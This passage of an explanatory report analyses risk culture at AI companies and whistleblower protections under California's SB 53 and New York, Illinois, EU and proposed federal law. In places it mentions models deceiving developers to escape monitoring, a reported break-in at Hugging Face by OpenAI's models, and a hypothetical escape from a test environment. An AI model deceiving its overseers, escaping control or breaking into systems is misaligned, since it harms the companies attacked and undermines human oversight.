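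These scores measure what companies write in their frameworks, not what they do. A company with an excellent risk culture would score close to zero if it never described that culture in its framework. A company can also score higher than its conduct warrants. xAI scored 50% for risk culture, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits, after promising in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also assessed only whether a commitment exists, not whether it is well designed.

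Some of the scores are already out of date. The researchers assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and left out a separate compliance framework it published in December 2025. They did not survey or interview staff, so the study cannot show whether employees at any of the 12 companies feel free to object to a release. The results are most useful for showing that the companies had promised little about culture, which left California little to enforce.

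### Whether anyone can audit a culture

The main objection to rules on culture is that they produce paperwork. A company told to promote a healthy culture will appoint someone to document one, and the documents will satisfy the regulator whatever the staff think. In its research on risk culture, ACCA, a professional body for accountants, found that box-ticking was prevalent, although interest in the subject was growing. The evidence came from surveys, roundtables and interviews, so it reflects what people in the field report about their own organisations.

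Measuring behaviour instead of documents does not fully solve the problem. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, warns that organisations may work to improve the measure rather than the system it is meant to track. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. If an AI company set each department a target for using the reporting channel, staff would probably file many trivial reports to meet it. IChemE also points out that companies tend to reward results without asking how staff achieved them. If an AI company pays bonuses for launches, its staff will learn more about its attitude to risk from those bonuses than from its culture policy.

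Without indicators, leaders have little to check their beliefs about their own company's risk culture against. The Department of Finance's *Element 3*, guidance for Australian government bodies, recommends breaking risk culture down into attributes that an organisation can measure. A first survey gives a baseline, and later ones show whether anything has changed. In *Safety culture assessments*, the Australian radiation regulator ARPANSA describes examining its own culture as sometimes confronting. The process can dispel the belief that "all is well" and reveal problems that only some teams knew about. The Institute of Internal Auditors – Australia's *Auditing Risk Culture* sets out a ten-step process for internal auditors, with behavioural indicators and a range of audit techniques.

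It is less certain that better scores lead to fewer disasters. *Safety Culture Assessment Guidance*, from Canada's former pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board, states that safety culture is a key factor in most high-consequence accidents, based on analysis of incidents around the world. Because such analysis starts from accidents, an investigator will find it easy to see a bad culture behind a pipeline explosion, and may never visit companies with similar habits that had no explosion. The link is plausible and widely accepted in high-risk industries, but this kind of evidence cannot show how much safety a company gains by improving its survey results.

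Bank supervisors have checked culture more closely than the Code provides for. The Dutch central bank employs psychologists who interview directors and observe board meetings. In Australia, a panel appointed by the banking regulator spent months examining Commonwealth Bank and reported in 2018 that financial success had made the bank complacent about other risks. The regulator then required it to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital. The inquiry is good evidence that outsiders with enough access can identify specific faults in a culture, but it gives little evidence that they can do so in time, because it began only after a money-laundering scandal.

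The AI Office would struggle to do similar work because its evaluation unit is small and will spend most of its time on models. It will have to rely largely on signatories' own records, which can reveal a bad culture more reliably than they can confirm a good one. A single proven case of retaliation, or a serious report that nobody answered, indicates a real problem, but good survey results mean little if the company chose the questions. The Office would probably learn more by asking each signatory for the five most serious safety objections its staff raised last year, and what happened to each, than by asking for its policy on culture.

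## Whistleblower protection and internal reporting channels

An employee whose managers ignore a safety objection can take it to someone else, but may lose their job for doing so. Whistleblower laws are meant to prevent this retaliation. The core example in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal think tank, is an employee who notices that their employer is breaking the law and reports it to the authorities. Many AI dangers don't fit this example. A company that trains a model capable of helping terrorists and then secures it poorly may not have broken any law, so an employee who warns the government may have no protection.

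In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, Right to Warn, that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*). They also objected to confidentiality agreements. A month earlier, Vox had reported that departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI soon released most former staff from the terms and told them it would not cancel their vested equity (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024).

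### What SB 53 gives employees in California

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. The sections give the most protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it causes injury or property loss, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

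It is unclear how many people this definition covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it could cover everyone who works on information security, because they protect model weights, or only the few safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk.

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They may also report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. In both cases they need "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, which means having facts that would lead a reasonable person to the same belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

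Other employees rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which protects only reports of legal violations.

| Who reports | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | A violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Not protected | Protected under section 1102.5 |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected |

The report must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, although employees can report legal violations to that office under section 1102.5. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that it is unclear whether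 a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

Frontier developers of any size may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports, or retaliate against a covered employee who makes one. This would have only partly helped Kokotajlo. OpenAI could not have stopped him from going to the Attorney General while he worked there, but he wanted to warn the public, and the section doesn't protect public statements. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice in every workplace and sending equivalents to new and remote staff, or by sending everyone a written notice each year and making sure they acknowledge it.

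Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. In practice, this requires a two-way messaging system that does not reveal the person's name. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

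The act doesn't define "reasonable". LawAI warns that a company could let its own lawyers run the channel, whose duty is to the company, not the employee. The act also doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to find out who made a report. In a team of six evaluators, a report's technical details alone might identify its author.

An employee who sues must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against them, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A list of planned redundancies that included the employee's name before they made the report would help the company much more than a bad appraisal written a week afterwards.

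The employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could stop the retaliation while the case continues. The court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether refusing the injunction would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

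### An evaluator's report

Suppose an evaluator at a large frontier developer tests whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. In three of 50 runs, its advice looks to her like a shortcut past a difficult step. Two virologists at the company tell her the advice would not work. She still believes the model is dangerous and reports it through the anonymous channel.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal reporting channel. The company must send her monthly updates, and its directors should see her report within the quarter. But her manager could recognise the test she describes and dismiss her.

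She needs reasonable cause as well as good faith to bring a retaliation claim under section 1107.1. A court might decide that she lacked reasonable cause after two experts corrected her. LawAI identified this mismatch between the standard for using the channel and the standard for protection. Section 1102.5 would not help her, because it also requires reasonable cause, and she has not reported a legal violation. She could still try a claim for wrongful dismissal under California's common law, which Luskin thinks gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's thresholds.

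If one of the virologists had agreed with her, she would probably have had reasonable cause even if both turned out to be wrong. The mismatch therefore matters most for hunches and early warnings, which a company should want to hear through an internal channel before anyone has proof.

A contractor doing the same tests has no right to use the channel and no claim under either section, and a confidentiality agreement could forbid him from reporting the danger. However, a contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that he is an employee. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors as well as employees, according to a California Assembly committee analysis from July 2025. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections for outside evaluation organisations were removed at the last minute.

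The outcome also changes if the evaluator is an employee with solid evidence of a smaller danger, such as a model that could help someone poison 40 people. Section 1107.1 does not protect a report of this danger, because the threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. She would be safer reporting a violation, if she can find one. For example, she could report the company for releasing the model if its safety framework had promised to hold back any model with such a test result.

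### How strong the protection is

The critics' best argument is that the threshold is too high. LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 people unprecedented and notes that New York's general law covers significant harm to even one person. The act also leaves out cyberattacks that a human directs a model to carry out, however much damage they do. Employees can report a risk before any harm has occurred, so Luskin's objection that the act reserves protection for dramatic events goes too far. But employees have to estimate how large the harm might be, and the people who know most about a new model often disagree about that.

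Anyone on staff may report a violation of SB 53, LawAI explains, which helps the act's defenders answer the complaint that it covers too few employees. Violations include materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unreported critical safety incidents and failures to follow the safety framework. For the first time, a software engineer who knows that a company's public account of its safety testing is false can report this to the state with legal protection.

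The penalties also look weak. The $1 million maximum under SB 53 applies to the transparency rules, whereas the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The equity that Kokotajlo risked was worth almost 200 times that fine. LawAI argues, however, that a private suit may be a better deterrent, because an employee who wins can obtain damages. Luskin is less optimistic, noting that the act, unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does not specify back pay or compensatory damages, and that it allows arbitration agreements, which can keep a dispute out of court.

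Even when the law fully protects a whistleblower, the government may not act on the report. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. In a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch, who report this result, do not say how many people responded, and Koch founded the initiative. The Attorney General's office has since said it is hiring an AI expert.

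### The first year and the Hugging Face break-in

No lawsuit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Outsiders can't tell how many employees have made reports, because SB 53 exempts those reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature an anonymised summary of the reports every year.

The best-known dismissals would be poor tests of SB 53's whistleblower section. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing the company in California, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns about its Grok chatbot. He lost his job in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), before SB 53 took effect. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising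 child-safety concerns, as Sayidali and colleagues report. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she could prove retaliation, harm to children from a chatbot would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

The public allegations that companies have broken SB 53 have come from outside the companies. In February, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model, but OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised for newer models, including those covering loss of control. An employee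 with reasonable cause to believe either allegation would have had legal protection for reporting it to the Attorney General.

According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing in August that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold" for a company report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth, deception by a model, requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk.

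Employees can report a danger earlier than that, but the same high threshold applies to their reports. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had warned the Attorney General in June that the models might escape from their test environment. The act lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from control, but she would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that an escape could do catastrophic harm as the act defines it. The actual break-in caused far less harm than that. She could have argued that models able to break into one company might attack a hospital next. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether current law would protect such a warning, so she would have risked her job without knowing whether a court would find her protected.

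An employee who thought OpenAI was breaking the law by not reporting the break-in could have claimed protection for telling the state, because the belief only had to be reasonable. That argument is now weaker for similar incidents, because the state has said the law did not require a report.

Evidence from staff would be particularly useful here because the outside investigators OpenAI let in had agreed not to examine how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, according to Mission Local. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The changes described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* concern monitoring and cybersecurity, not employees' rights.

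### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state Attorney General. Cooley notes that the March 2026 amendment removed these protections. The amendment left the act without an anonymous reporting channel or a duty to inform staff of their rights.

People who work on AI in New York still have the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, which is broader than California's in two ways. It covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. The contractor in the example above and the evaluator who feared that 40 people might be poisoned would therefore both have much better claims in New York than in California. They would still need a reasonable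 belief in the danger, and they would usually have to try to notify their employer before going to a public body.

From January 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to people who report, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries. Covered employees can also use the state Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. California's SB 53 already requires the same updates and summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* presents the Illinois channel as going beyond California's rules.

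The law firm also notes that individuals cannot sue under the Illinois act. An employee who suffers retaliation would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has covered good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

### The EU directive and the AI Office's channel

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive, Directive 2019/1937, to reports of breaches of the Act. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, this protection applies from August 2026. The Directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also go directly to the authorities and,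 in some cases, such as imminent danger to the public, they may go to the press.

The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. A company that knows of a serious danger and does nothing has probably breached its duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risk, and an employee can report that breach. The Directive therefore covers many dangers that would be legal under a narrower statute, and employees do not have to estimate the number of victims. This reduces the gap in protection criticized in the 2024 letter.

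In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter said existing whistleblower protections were limited. They recommended a dedicated AI Office channel that would allow anonymous communication and give whistleblowers the same rights they have under national reporting channels, including deadlines for a response. The Office opened a channel that November.

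Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use the European channel if they find no expert alternative at home. This would be risky for an engineer in San Francisco. The AI Office can receive her report, but it cannot reinstate her under California law, and SB 53's list of recipients includes no foreign authority. If her employer has signed the Code, she could cite the Code's example of not retaliating against people who inform authorities, but that would not give her a claim of her own in a California court.

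### Voluntary channels

Control A.3.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 calls for an organisation to set up a process for reporting concerns about its role in an AI system throughout the system's life. The accompanying guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reporting and protection from reprisals. An organisation may exclude a control if it can justify doing so, and certification does not give a dismissed employee the right to sue.

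Companies can also publish their own whistleblowing policies. OpenAI published one after insiders complained in July 2024 that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require them to get permission before speaking to regulators, which the company denied. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the policy as general and lacking specific guarantees. Most of OpenAI's staff work at will, which means the company can normally dismiss them without giving a reason, so a policy without firm guarantees offers them little protection.

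### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of victims. It would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force these disputes into arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote, and note that the amendment covers contractors. The amendment was still pending when they wrote in August.

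Another proposal, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If the final text overrode the Labor Code sections, covered employees in California could lose their right to report dangers that are catastrophic but legal, unless Congress enacted a replacement at the same time.
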